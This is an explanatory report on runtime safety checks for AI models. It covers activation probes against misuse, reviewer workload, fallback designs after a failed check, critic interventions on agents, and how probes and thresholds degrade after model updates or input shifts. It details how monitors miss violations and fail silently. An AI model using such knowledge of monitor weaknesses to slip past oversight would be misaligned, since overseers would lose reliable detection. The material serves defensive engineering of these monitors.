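Oldfield and colleagues trained each stage without changing the earlier ones, so the probe still works if it stops early. On harmful requests, the cascade often matched the full probe while using only slightly more parameters on average than a weighted sum. But the full probe's F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, was only 0.04 to 1.35 points out of 100 higher than the weighted sum's on the four models tested. A simple probe already takes almost no compute compared with the model, so the main benefit of this method is a modest gain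 in accuracy without calling a second model.

### Probes in Gemini

At least one AI company reports in its own research that it runs probes in its products. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind write that their findings informed the successful deployment of probes against misuse, specifically cyberattacks, in versions of Gemini that the public uses. Because the findings only "informed" the deployment, the probes in use may differ from the ones tested and may have different error rates.

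### Reviewers' hours

The running cost is a small part of what a check costs. Gao measured neither the cost of human review nor the cost of blocking people wrongly, but the assistant gives an idea of the proportions. Suppose a reviewer needs three minutes per request, and that reading the activations takes 0.23 milliseconds, the highest figure measured for the image-and-text models. For a million answers:

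| Task | Number of requests | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Running the probe | 1,000,000 | 4 minutes of computing |
| Reviewing the alarms | 7,235 | 362 hours of work |
| Labelling cases to certify a false-alarm rate of 0.066% | 4,540 | 227 hours of work |
| Reading silent requests to find about ten misses | 27,700 | 1,385 hours of work |

Labelling is needed only occasionally, but the review work recurs with every million answers. A cascade may therefore save more in reviewers' time than in computing. Suppose a language model reads each alarm first, dismisses 90% of the false ones and keeps 95% of the correct ones. About 1,270 alarms remain, nearly half of them correct, and reviewing them takes 63 hours instead of 362. However, the model also dismisses 32 correct alarms, so 32 more high-stakes answers go out without review.

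The checks also delay customers. Without the language model, 6,593 people with acceptable requests wait for a reviewer, compared with about 660 when it is used. For someone with a harmless but urgent question, that wait may matter far more than any delay from the probe.

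## What should happen after a check fails?

When the assistant's check raises an alarm, the answer is held for a reviewer. Other systems respond to a failed check by shutting down, trying again or handing the work to a backup. The wrong response can do more damage than the fault that triggered it, as happened in two software failures that have been documented in detail.

### Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket launched on 4 June 1996 and broke up about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to a number too large for the space reserved for it.

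Ariane 5 had two units with identical hardware and software that measured which way the rocket pointed and how it moved. One was active while the other stood by. Part of the software aligned each unit's sensors before lift-off. This calculation had no use in flight, but it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. On earlier Ariane rockets, this let engineers resume an interrupted countdown without a new alignment, which took at least 45 minutes. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need this, but its engineers kept software that had worked well on Ariane 4.

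One result of the calculation depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The software converted it from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4 the value stayed safely below the limit, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast. About 30 seconds after lift-off:

1. The value passed the limit in the standby unit. The processor detected the error and the unit shut down.
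2. About 0.05 seconds later, the active unit shut down for the same reason.
3. The active unit sent a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer read as flight data.
4. The main computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, to correct a deviation that had not happened.
5. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, the boosters tore loose, and the rocket destroyed itself as designed.

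The processor correctly detected that the number didn't fit. Engineers had found seven variables that could cause such an error and added protection for four. They left the other three unprotected to limit the processor's workload, believing that physical limits or wide margins made an error impossible.

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board blamed the loss of the rocket more on the decision to stop the processor than on the error itself. The specification required a unit that detected such an error to report it, store the details and shut down. Shutting down makes sense after a random hardware fault, because the other unit probably still works, but it is useless after a design fault, which both units share. The Board recommended switching off the alignment function at lift-off and never allowing a sensor to stop sending its best estimate. According to ESA's *Ariane 501 Presentation of Inquiry Board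 report*, the corrective measures also included a review of how the rocket handled double failures.

### Would a contract have saved the rocket?

Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, argued that the real mistake was to reuse the Ariane 4 software without a precise statement of what it required. They proposed a precondition requiring the value passed to the conversion routine to be no larger than a stated maximum. Their answer to whether this would have prevented the loss was "probably yes". The assertion might have failed during testing. More importantly, reviewers who compared every call with its precondition would have noticed that Ariane 5 violated this one. They didn't expect the assertion to run in flight, because the processor had little spare capacity.

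Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, found mistakes in the proposed precondition. The precondition took an integer, but the error occurred while the software was producing that integer, so the unit would have failed before checking it. The precondition also had no lower bound, so a large negative number would have passed.

Even a correct precondition might not have helped the reviewers. The project's partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the units' specification, so a reviewer could not have calculated how large the value would become. The tests also lacked the trajectory data. Garlington argued that a realistic test of the whole system would have exposed the fault without contracts, and the Inquiry Board also thought such a test could have detected it. Jézéquel later replied that the article had been much less ambitious than Garlington supposed.

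Garlington's objections suggest that "probably" is too confident. A written precondition would at least have shown reviewers a limit to ask about. But checking it in flight would not have saved the rocket, because a failed assertion would have raised an error, and the specification required the unit to shut down after any error.

### The outage at Cloudflare

Cloudflare runs a network that carries traffic for many websites. One of its products uses a machine-learning model to score each request on whether a person or an automated program (bot) sent it. The model depends on a file listing the traits, or features, it should consider, and Cloudflare's software rebuilds this file every five minutes.

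Cloudflare (2025) describes how this file brought down much of its network on 18 November 2025. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on a database. The query that built the file was written on the assumption that only one set of tables would be visible, and it now returned duplicates from a second set. The file usually listed about 60 features, and the program that read it had reserved memory for 200. The new file exceeded that limit. The program's check returned an error, but the calling code did not handle it, so the program stopped and visitors to customers' websites saw error pages.

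For a while the network kept recovering and failing again, because only part of the database had the new permissions, so each new file could be good or bad. This pattern led engineers to suspect an attack. They restored most traffic at 14:30 by putting back an earlier file.

The check correctly rejected the oversized file, but the program could have kept running with the previous one, and most visitors would probably have noticed nothing. Cloudflare has since said that it will treat files it generates itself as cautiously as files from users, and add more switches for turning features off across the network.

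An older version of the program, still in use for some customers, kept running and gave every request a score of zero. Customers who used the scores to block bots therefore turned away many people, while those who didn't use the scores noticed no difference.

Ariane's main computer and Cloudflare's older program both treated a failure as an ordinary value and kept running. The same could happen in the assistant if its probe crashed. If the software filled in a score of 0, every request would pass, and if it filled in 1, every request would go to a reviewer. A separate "no score" result would let the company choose how to respond and tell its engineers that the probe had stopped.

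### Restoring an earlier state

Software engineers have long had a design for recovering from faults they have not yet found. Randell and Xu (2025), in *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations*, date it to a paper of 1975. A recovery block contains several versions of one operation and a test that any acceptable result must pass. Melliar-Smith (1983), in *Development of Software Fault-Tolerance Techniques*, gives an example that sorts a list of numbers. In words:

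```
ensure   the list is in order and its sum has not changed
by       the newest sorting routine
else by  an older routine
else by  a slow and simple routine
else     report a failure
```

The program runs the newest routine and tests the result. If the test fails, the program restores every variable the routine changed and runs the next version. Nobody has to diagnose the fault first, because restoring the variables undoes everything the faulty routine did.

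The design needs a good acceptance test, but this one would pass a routine that turned 3, 1, 2 into 2, 2, 2, because the result is in order and still adds up to 6.

The versions must also fail independently. Melliar-Smith separates random coding mistakes, which affect one version, from design faults, which affect all versions and the test. Suppose the two cause wrong results at rates *f* and *F*, and the test misses a share *g* of the errors from coding mistakes. For a single recovery block, the rate of undetected errors is then approximately

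*gf* + *F*, instead of *f* + *F* without one.

If coding mistakes spoil 9 runs in 10,000 and design faults spoil 1, a recovery block whose test misses 10% of the failures from coding mistakes lowers the total from 10 to 1.9. It doesn't prevent the failure from design faults. But careful testing before release removes mostly coding mistakes. If that testing leaves only 1 of the 9 coding failures, the recovery block lowers the total only from 2 to 1.1. Melliar-Smith concluded that recovery blocks alone would not make flight-control software reliable enough.

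Finally, the program must be able to undo what it did. It can restore a variable but not unsend an email. If several processes exchange data, restoring one to an earlier state may force the others to go back too, which may then force the first to go back further. Randell and Xu call this the domino effect, and warn that a single error can leave all the processes unable to recover.

### A simpler controller in reserve

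In the Simplex design, the backup is deliberately simpler than the program it replaces. Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* starts with the example of sorting. A fast program that nobody can prove correct sorts the list, but a small proven component only lets it rearrange the items, so it can't replace them with an ordered list such as 2, 2, 2. If the result is out of order or late, a slow program with a proof of correctness sorts the list instead.

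Sorting is easy to check, but often nobody can tell whether a steering command is correct. In that case, Simplex checks only whether the simple controller could still keep the system safe after the command. Suppose a car is travelling towards an obstacle at 20 metres per second and its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second. It needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. A monitor that checks ten times a second must allow another 2 metres for the distance covered between checks. The complex controller can issue any command while the obstacle is more than 42 metres away, and after that the simple controller brakes.

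Simplex requires a rule for when to switch and a backup that can take over in time. According to Sha, engineers must also verify that faults in the complex program can't corrupt the backup, and that the backup works despite them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the backup can do much less than the main program. Often it just stops the machine, although an aircraft needs more than that. The Boeing 777's secondary controller uses control laws that were developed for the 747 and had been in service for over 25 years.

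A backup with a different design protects against the kind of fault that destroyed Ariane 5, which was shared by identical copies of the software. Such shared faults are the main concern about digital control software in nuclear plants, and *GURU* (2026) describes diverse designs as the established defence. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that correlated faults are common in learned components too. Diversity doesn't remove all of them. In the 1990 experiment, the student who rewrote a whole program as a check repeated most of its failures.

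### What can a language model fall back on?

Nobody has a simple, proven program that can answer a customer's questions, and nobody has found an equivalent of stopping distance for a conversation. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls the use of such designs for language-model agents an open question. When a check fails, a company can still have the software refuse, generate another answer, use another model or ask a person.

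A refusal is the closest equivalent to stopping the machine. A fixed message sent by the software can't share the model's faults. But getting no answer may harm someone who asks what to do after an overdose, so the message should at least direct them to urgent help. Stopping can also be dangerous partway through a task. If an agent has taken money from one account and not yet paid it into another, neither stopping nor continuing is clearly safe. The designers have to create a safe default in advance, for instance by making the withdrawal and deposit a single operation that happens either completely or not at all.

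Generating another answer with the same model resembles switching to Ariane's second unit. The assistant's check reads activations from the request, so a new answer would not change the score. A check on the answer might pass on a second attempt, but that would not always mean the problem was gone.

Suppose a model gives wrong answers 20% of the time, and a check catches 80% of the wrong answers and wrongly flags 5% of the right ones. The software generates new answers until one passes. If every attempt at every question has a 20% chance of being wrong, then 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.76), or 5%, of the released answers are wrong. Suppose instead that the model always gets the same fifth of questions wrong. Each new attempt at one of these questions is another chance for the check to miss the error. If the misses are independent, a wrong answer gets through within five attempts with probability 1 −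 0.8⁵, or 67%. Withholding the answer after the first alarm would keep that probability at 20%.

When Anthropic's checks block a request to Claude Fable 5, its software reruns the request on an Opus model in the same conversation. It uses Opus 5 for biology and chemistry and Opus 4.8 for cyberattack techniques. The checks also read files and search results, so material the user never typed can trigger a block. Opus 5 and 5.5 have a similar arrangement, but users can turn off model switching. If they do, according to Anthropic, a flagged request pauses the conversation until the user edits the request or chooses a weaker model.

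Unlike a Simplex backup, the Opus models have not been proven safe. They are less capable, so they probably give an attacker less help, which makes them a suitable fallback when a check detects misuse. They would be much less suitable when a check detects a wrong answer, because a weaker model may make the same mistakes and others.

Tests of Fable 5 in June 2026 give some idea of how much the handover helps users. On an index by the testing company Vals AI, Fable 5 scored 75.14% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and 74.92% when each block counted as a failure. The difference was much larger in the subjects that the checks cover. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on graduate-level science questions with the handover, and drastically lower when blocks counted as failures.

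Users also need to know that a handover has happened. At first, Fable 5 did not tell users when it gave a weaker response to some requests about building AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that, after researchers complained, Anthropic said it would show users when the model changed and give developers a reason for each flagged request. Someone testing Fable 5 who unknowingly gets a weaker model's answer will mistake it for Fable 5's, much as Ariane's main computer processed the diagnostic pattern as flight data.

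Human review is the response least likely to share the model's faults, although a persuasive draft answer can mislead a reviewer too. Sha requires any backup to be available in time, which is difficult with human reviewers. If the probe suddenly flagged every request, the queue would grow and urgent cases would wait behind harmless ones. Some companies limit service in the meantime. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that the company may temporarily limit access during a review if suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, and that legitimate security work may occasionally trigger these limits. OpenAI also offers users a faster model, which may be less capable, when additional checks delay their requests.

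### When acting on good alarms does harm

Even an accurate alarm can make a system worse if the response to it disrupts work that was going well. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested this on agents that answer questions and carry out tasks in several steps. They trained a small language model, the critic, to predict after each step whether the agent would eventually fail. Its AUROC was 0.94 on tasks it had not seen. The critic read text rather than activations, but an internal check could trigger the same responses.

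When the critic predicted failure, the software responded in one of two ways. It either undid the agent's latest action and let it try again (rollback), or let the action stand and added a warning. It could intervene up to three times in a task. The tests were HotPotQA, which has questions that require facts from several documents, GAIA, a set of varied assistant tasks, and ALFWorld, a simulated household. With the critic's raw scores, the agents' success rates were:

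| Test and agent | No critic | Rollback | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA: Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 53.3% | 51.3% |
| HotPotQA: GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 67.3% |
| HotPotQA: MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.0% | 34.7% |
| GAIA: Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | 8.9% |
| GAIA: GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3% | 23.3% |
| GAIA: MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 13.3% | 12.2% |
| ALFWorld: Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 7.9% | 8.6% |
| ALFWorld: GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 15.3% |
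| ALFWorld: MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% | 15.3% |

Let *p* be the share of tasks that fail without the critic. Intervention rescues a share *r* of these and spoils a share *d* of the tasks that would have succeeded. The success rate therefore changes by

*pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*,

which is positive only if *p* > *d* / (*r* + *d*).

In a trial of Qwen on 50 ALFWorld tasks, *p* was 89%, *r* about 12% and *d* about 56%. With those values of *r* and *d*, intervention could help only if more than 82% of tasks failed without it, and 89% did. The success rate rose by 4.7 percentage points in the trial and by at most 2.8 on all 202 tasks. The trial's percentages are consistent with 150 runs, of which only 16 succeeded without the critic, so the estimate of *d* is rough.

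Nearly all the harm came from interventions in an agent's first two steps, on tasks where it would otherwise have succeeded immediately. After a single rollback, an agent often abandoned a correct answer and began an unnecessary search, which triggered more interventions, and it often did not recover. More detailed warnings did not reliably help. When the agent's own explanation of the problem replaced the standard warning, Qwen's success rate on HotPotQA was 54.0% instead of 49.7%, but MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

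Vasudev and colleagues conclude that the critic's accuracy matters less than how an agent responds to correction. They have good evidence that the agent matters, since the same critic barely affected GLM on HotPotQA but lowered MiniMax's score by 26 points. But their results also suggest that the critic was less accurate than its AUROC implies.

Without an alarm, the agent works exactly as before. So apart from chance variation, the 26 successes lost per 100 MiniMax runs must all have come from runs that would have succeeded but set off an alarm. Since 64 in 100 runs would have succeeded, the critic raised a false alarm on at least 40% of those. The AUROC was measured on single steps from all stages of a run, but an alarm at any step affected the whole run, and the first steps mattered most. On Qwen, the success rate was 51% with the critic's alarms and 49% with random alarms at the same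 rate.

A perfect critic, which intervened only on runs that would otherwise fail, would have raised success on HotPotQA by 4.0 to 7.7 points. For MiniMax, avoiding false alarms would have turned a 26-point loss into a 4-point gain. The small gain supports the argument that agents often can't use a correction even when they need one. Letting an agent finish the task twice and always choosing the better result would have gained 6.7 to 11.0 points. This takes more computation and is possible only if the attempts don't have lasting effects, such as paying twice.

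Vasudev and colleagues recommend measuring *r* and *d* in a trial on 50 to 100 tasks, with and without intervention, before a company lets a critic act. Logging alone could not measure them, because both depend on what happens after the software responds.

### Where is the fault?

Someone eventually has to repair the cause, whatever the immediate response. When the assertion r < y fails in the division program, the computer reports the line and the values of r and y. If both are 5, the programmer will soon look at how the loop handles equal values.

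A failed assertion shows that there is an error, but not necessarily what caused it. Melliar-Smith uses "error" for incorrect information in the program's state and "fault" for whatever produced it. Often, several changes could each have prevented the same failure, so deciding which part is faulty takes judgement. Engineers could have saved Ariane 5 by protecting the conversion, stopping the alignment at lift-off or keeping the processor running. Under Jézéquel and Meyer's precondition, the fault would lie with the Ariane 5 software that called the old routine with too large a value. The Inquiry Board instead blamed the specification and design of the unit that contained the routine.

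When an internal check fails, an engineer has much less to start from, only a score, a layer and perhaps the token that scored highest. The fault could be in the routing code, the probe, the threshold or the network, or the policy might be unclear about whether the request is high-stakes.

The repair depends on whether the reviewer finds the fault in the routing code or in the probe. If the alarm came from a question about a lost pension that the routing code had filed under general enquiries, a programmer can add "pension" to the list of keywords, and the change affects only requests that contain the word. If it came from the harmless question about collecting food through an emergency exit, the probe misread the question, and it has no single line to correct. Each of the probe's weights affects the score of nearly every request, so lowering a few of them to fix this one could hide real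 violations elsewhere. The practical repair is to add the question to the labelled examples and fit the probe again.

### Failures as training data

*Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) makes this kind of repair the main purpose of a check. Its assertions are short programs that test a model's inputs and outputs, not its activations. One fails if a car disappears from the model's output for a single frame of a video and then returns. Another fails if detections of an object from a vehicle's camera and laser scanner conflict, which shows that at least one is wrong but not which.

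Each assertion took at most 60 lines of code, and 88% to 100% of the cases they flagged were real errors. They often caught errors that the model made with high confidence, which a check on the model's own uncertainty would miss.

Kang and colleagues used the flagged cases in two ways, one of which was to have people label some of them and then train the model on the results. To select cases for labelling, their method first picked at random from those each assertion had flagged. After each round of training, it counted how often each assertion still failed and took more new cases from the assertions whose failures had fallen most. If failures of the disappearing-car assertion fell from 1,000 to 800, and those of another fell from 1,000 to 950, the method would choose the disappearing-car assertion four times as often. The method cut labelling costs by up to 40% compared with choosing the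 cases where the model was least certain.

The other way needed no new human labels. If a car appeared in the frames before and after a gap, the software estimated its position in the gap and used that as a training label. These labels raised the models' scores by up to 46%, which would take a score of 20 to about 29.

A model can also satisfy an assertion without being right. If it misses the car in all three frames, the disappearing-car assertion passes. Separately labelled data is therefore needed to confirm that fewer failures mean a more accurate model.

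More recently, Anthropic used a check's mistakes to repair it. The biology classifier for Fable 5 had blocked many harmless requests, so Anthropic revised the written rules for what the classifier should block, asked experts to comment, produced new training data and retrained it. Anthropic then tested the new version and reported that it blocked far fewer harmless requests while still generally catching harmful research and research with both good and dangerous uses. The test was necessary because retraining can change the result for any request, whereas relaxing one precondition in a program leaves the others unchanged.

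Reviewing alarms and complaints mostly turns up a check's false alarms, because a violation that raises no alarm usually goes unnoticed. If the company behind the assistant retrained its probe only on the cases that reviewers had seen, the training data would include no examples of the violations the probe had missed, which are the most important ones to add.

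## Does a check stay valid when the inputs or the model change?

Engineers fit an internal check to one version of a model and to the requests from one period, and both soon change. An assertion can also become outdated when its program changes. Suppose the bank in Meyer's example starts charging fees. The program subtracts each fee from the balance, but the invariant still requires the balance to equal total deposits minus total withdrawals. The invariant fails as soon as a customer pays a fee, even though the program is correct and the assertion is wrong.

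The repair is easy because the failed line names the variables, and they still mean what they did before. The programmer adds a list of fees and subtracts its total too. If someone renames the list of withdrawals but forgets to update the assertion, the program normally won't compile. Declared names and types don't catch every problem, though. The horizontal velocity in the Ariane software kept its name and type when the rocket changed, and nobody noticed that its values could now grow too large.

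### Replacing a component

Software engineers have an explicit rule for replacing a whole component. The new one may demand no more of its callers than the old one did, and it must promise no less. Let P and Q be the old precondition and postcondition, and P′ and Q′ the new ones. For every call that satisfies P, the rule requires that

P implies P′, and Q′ implies Q.

In Meyer's courier example, a new firm can take over the old contract if it accepts parcels of up to 8 kilograms and delivers within three hours, but not if it limits parcels to 3 kilograms or takes six hours.

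The rule protects only what the contract mentions. If a programmer replaces the bank's list of deposits with a running total, callers that ask only for the balance will still work, but code that reads the list directly will break. This is why programmers usually hide such variables from the rest of the program. A probe resembles code that reads a hidden variable. A new language model may accept the same requests and give answers at least as good, but no contract covers the 1,203rd number at layer 17, so a probe that reads it may stop working.

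Training can change that number's role. It adjusts the weights to reduce errors in the output, and those errors don't depend on where a layer stores information, as long as later layers can use it. In the earlier example with two neurons, concept A changed the activations by (1, 1) and concept B by (1, −1), so a probe could detect A from the sum. Suppose further training rotates both directions by 90 degrees. A now changes the activations by (−1, 1) and B by (1, 1), so the old probe responds to B and ignores A. If the later layers have adapted, the model's answers may be the same as before.

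The meaning of a direction can change even if its location doesn't. If a company trains its assistant further on contracts and court rulings, a direction that used to respond to risky requests might start responding to any legal language.

These questions come up often, because each new model release raises them again for probes like the ones Google runs on Gemini. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

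### Old probes on updated models

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) fitted probes to two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and applied them unchanged to updated versions of those models. The probes detected harmful requests, high-stakes requests, personal information, and requests that a model should refuse. Duan tested them at six layers, with five probes for each combination.

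The twelve updates were of two main kinds. Quantization stores a model's numbers with fewer digits to save memory. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model. The method used here, LoRA, adds a small set of new weights, which a company can keep separate or merge into the old ones. QLoRA adds them to a quantized model. Some updates were publicly available only for Qwen, which left 2,520 cases. Duan counted a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 as a big drop.

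| Update | Cases | Median change in AUROC | Big drop | AUROC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, five methods | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate weights | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Across all updates, the probes for personal information had a big drop in 57% of cases and the refusal probes in only 8%. The high-stakes probes had a big drop in 132 of 420 fine-tuning cases (31%) and in none of the 210 quantization cases, as calculated from Duan's figures. These probes used examples built from templates, so the assistant's probe might do better or worse. The cases also share two models and a few datasets, so they are much weaker evidence than 2,520 independent trials would be.

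Most of the information was still in the updated model, but it had moved. In 42 cases, Duan fitted a new probe to the updated model and recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC.

Duan also tried to predict the losses before running the updated models, using the kind of update, the layer and measurements of the original probe. For kinds of update the predictor had not seen, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.72 (1 is a perfect ordering), compared with 0.58 for the best table of past averages. For a model it had not seen, the predictor reached 0.67 and the table 0.64, a smaller gain than Duan had required in advance. These predictions can help an engineer decide which probes to test first, but Duan warns against using them instead of a test.

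The repair that took the least work was realignment. An engineer runs the same unlabelled texts through both models, fits a matrix that maps the new activations close to the old ones, and then applies the old probe to the converted activations. In the two-neuron example, the matrix would undo the 90-degree turn. Of 216 cases in this test, 111 needed repair, and realignment repaired all of them. Duan counted a probe as repaired if it recovered half of its lost AUROC, which is a lenient standard. But recovery was often better than that, and the probes for harmful requests and personal information returned to about their original AUROC.

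Tsatsos (2026) reported a more optimistic result in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. Tsatsos fitted probes for unsafe requests to four base models, then applied them to two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a model trained on reasoning text written by a stronger model. In the successors, the direction that separated unsafe from safe requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

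A 30-degree turn has little effect on a probe, because cos 30°, or 87%, of the separation between the two groups still lies along the old direction. If the scores within each group don't spread out more, most pairs of examples keep their order.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Tsatsos used requests from XSTest, a collection in which safe and unsafe requests contain the same alarming words. Duan also used XSTest for the refusal probes, which were the most stable. Neither result justifies assuming that a probe for another concept will still work after an update.

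### A threshold can fail when the ranking survives

AUROC can also stay the same while the alarms change. In the earlier example of seven requests, a threshold of 0.65 caught the violations that scored 0.9 and 0.7 and passed the acceptable request that scored 0.6. Suppose an update lowers every score by 0.1. The order is unchanged, so the AUROC is still 11/12, but the same threshold now catches only one violation. If the update raises every score by 0.1, the check catches the same two violations but also raises a false alarm on the acceptable request.

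Shire and Kim (2026) measured how model updates affect a probe's false-alarm rate in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They fitted probes on older versions of public models to detect harmful requests, and set each threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate. Then they applied each probe and threshold unchanged to the newer version of the model. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one.

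The largest increase came with the change from the base version of Mistral-7B to its chat version, which raised the false-alarm rate from 1.01% to 15.12% but lowered AUROC by only 0.0058. An increase of that size would turn the 6,593 false alarms in the assistant's million answers into almost 99,000, which would take reviewers nearly 5,000 hours. A later update of the Mistral chat model had the opposite effect, reducing detection from 73.8% to 36.5% while AUROC barely changed. Duan's criteria, which use only AUROC, would have flagged none of the 18 comparisons.

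Most of the large changes occurred between a base model and its chat version. Updates from one chat model to another usually had less effect, but Shire and Kim also changed the input format between the two sets of tests, so they don't attribute the difference to the kind of update.

An engineer can correct the false-alarm rate simply by running stored acceptable requests through the new model and resetting the threshold from their scores. With 1,000 stored requests, this brought the average rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine comparisons where Shire and Kim tried it. Resetting the threshold can't restore lost detection, which depends on how well the old probe separates the new model's activations.

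Realignment often did not fix the threshold. The false-alarm rate was still too high or too low by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests with one way of fitting the matrix, and in 13 of 27 with another that allows only rotations and reflections. After realigning a probe, an engineer should therefore set its threshold again.

The stored requests need no new labels, because a request for advice about a pension is high-stakes whichever model processes it. The company would have to repeat the computation, but not the 227 hours of labelling in the earlier example. A check that predicts the model's own behaviour, such as a refusal probe, may need new labels. If the new model refuses different requests, somebody has to record its refusals before calibrating the probe.

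### When the inputs change

Suppose a company updates its assistant's model and opens the service to a second country in the same week, and the number of alarms doubles. An engineer can separate the two causes by running stored requests from before that week through both models. Any difference in the scores, apart from rounding, comes from the model. Running the old and new requests through the same model shows the effect of the inputs.

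New inputs can invalidate a check even when the model hasn't changed, as new tasks did on AgentDojo and very long prompts did for some of the Gemini probes. A probe's inputs may differ from its training text from the first day, because companies often fit probes to text that neither their customers nor their own model wrote. Every update also changes the text that a probe on answers reads, because the new model writes differently. In a small comparison of 12 cases, Duan found that after an update, AUROC fell by 0.082 for probes on answers and by 0.030 for probes on requests. The comparison doesn't show how much of the extra loss came from new wording.

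A shift detector tests whether inputs resemble the data a network learned from. In *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems*, Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues (2025) tried six detectors on five collections of images. They trained a network on images from one setting, such as one group of wildlife cameras, and tested it on images from other settings. The last column gives the best detector's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on familiar and on shifted images. Guessing would give 50%.

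| Images | Network's accuracy, familiar | Network's accuracy, shifted | Best detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife cameras | 91% | 31% | 89% |
| Objects in various surroundings | 94% | 24% to 27% | 90% |
| Office objects, different cameras | 39% | 5% | 89% |
| Objects in photographs and drawings | 40% | 11% to 30% | 61% |
| Growths in the bowel | 87% | 33% to 74% | 75% |

No detector was best on every test. One that used the network's confidence in its answer scored 90% on objects in various surroundings but only 52% on photographs and drawings.

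Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues then used the detectors to estimate a network's current accuracy without labels. If a detector flags a share *t* of recent inputs, has a detection rate *d* and a false-alarm rate *f*, the share of inputs that have really shifted is approximately

*p* = (*t* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*).

Suppose a detector for the wildlife cameras catches 90% of shifted images, wrongly flags 10% of familiar ones and has flagged 26% of this week's images. The estimated share of shifted images, *p*, is then (0.26 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 20%. If the network is 91% accurate on familiar images and 31% accurate on shifted ones, its estimated accuracy this week is 0.8 × 91% + 0.2 × 31%, or 79%. The usual test on familiar images would have given 91% regardless of what the cameras recorded. In simulations with different shares of shifted images, estimates made with the detector were typically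 wrong by 1 to 10 percentage points.

The method assumes that a new shift lowers accuracy about as much as the shifts already tested. For the bowel images, accuracy was 74% on one unfamiliar collection and 33% on another, so an estimate based on the first would be far too high for the second. Each batch of images in the simulations was also either entirely familiar or entirely shifted, which made the test somewhat easier.

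A detector may also react to a change that does no harm. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, monitored the scores of four classifiers that judge whether text is safe. The monitor detected 86.8% of the shifts, after an average of about 40 steps. But most of the shifted texts were harmful requests, which the monitor compared with harmless ones, so the scores should change even if every classifier still works correctly. An alarm from a shift detector is therefore a reason to label some recent requests and test the check on them.

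### What a check needs at each update

In regression testing, programmers rerun a stored set of tests after every change to find out whether something that worked has broken. A company can similarly run a fixed set of labelled requests through each new model. The results are harder to interpret than those of ordinary tests, where one failure is enough to show a problem. Suppose a check caught 192 of 300 violations before an update and catches 180 after it. If it now misses 20 that it used to catch and catches 8 that it used to miss, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven less than 4% of the time. If those numbers are 62 and 50, chance would do so about 30% of the time. The engineer can tell these situations apart only by using the same requests both times.

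As customers' requests change, recent cases also need to be added to the set to test whether the check still suits those requests. The old cases remain useful for seeing what the update did.

An assertion such as r < y has no threshold to set, so regression testing does not include recalibration. In *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues suggest recalibrating monitors at regular intervals as part of maintenance. A new model is a reason to recalibrate immediately. Shire and Kim's results also offer a quick test of whether the old threshold still works. Comparing how many stored acceptable requests exceeded the threshold before and after an update identified 94% of the cases where the false-alarm rate had doubled or halved, and correctly cleared 89% of the others.

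Finally, the company needs a rule for withdrawing a check, for instance by letting it log alarms but no longer block answers. Regression testing supplies part of this rule, since many teams refuse to release a program that fails its tests, but inputs can change long after a release. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a rule that would suit this case, which raises an alarm when the average error since monitoring began exceeds the original error by more than a preset tolerance. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) tested a similar rule on image classifiers that adjust themselves while in use. The rule raised an alarm within 25 steps on badly corrupted images and raised none on normal ones.

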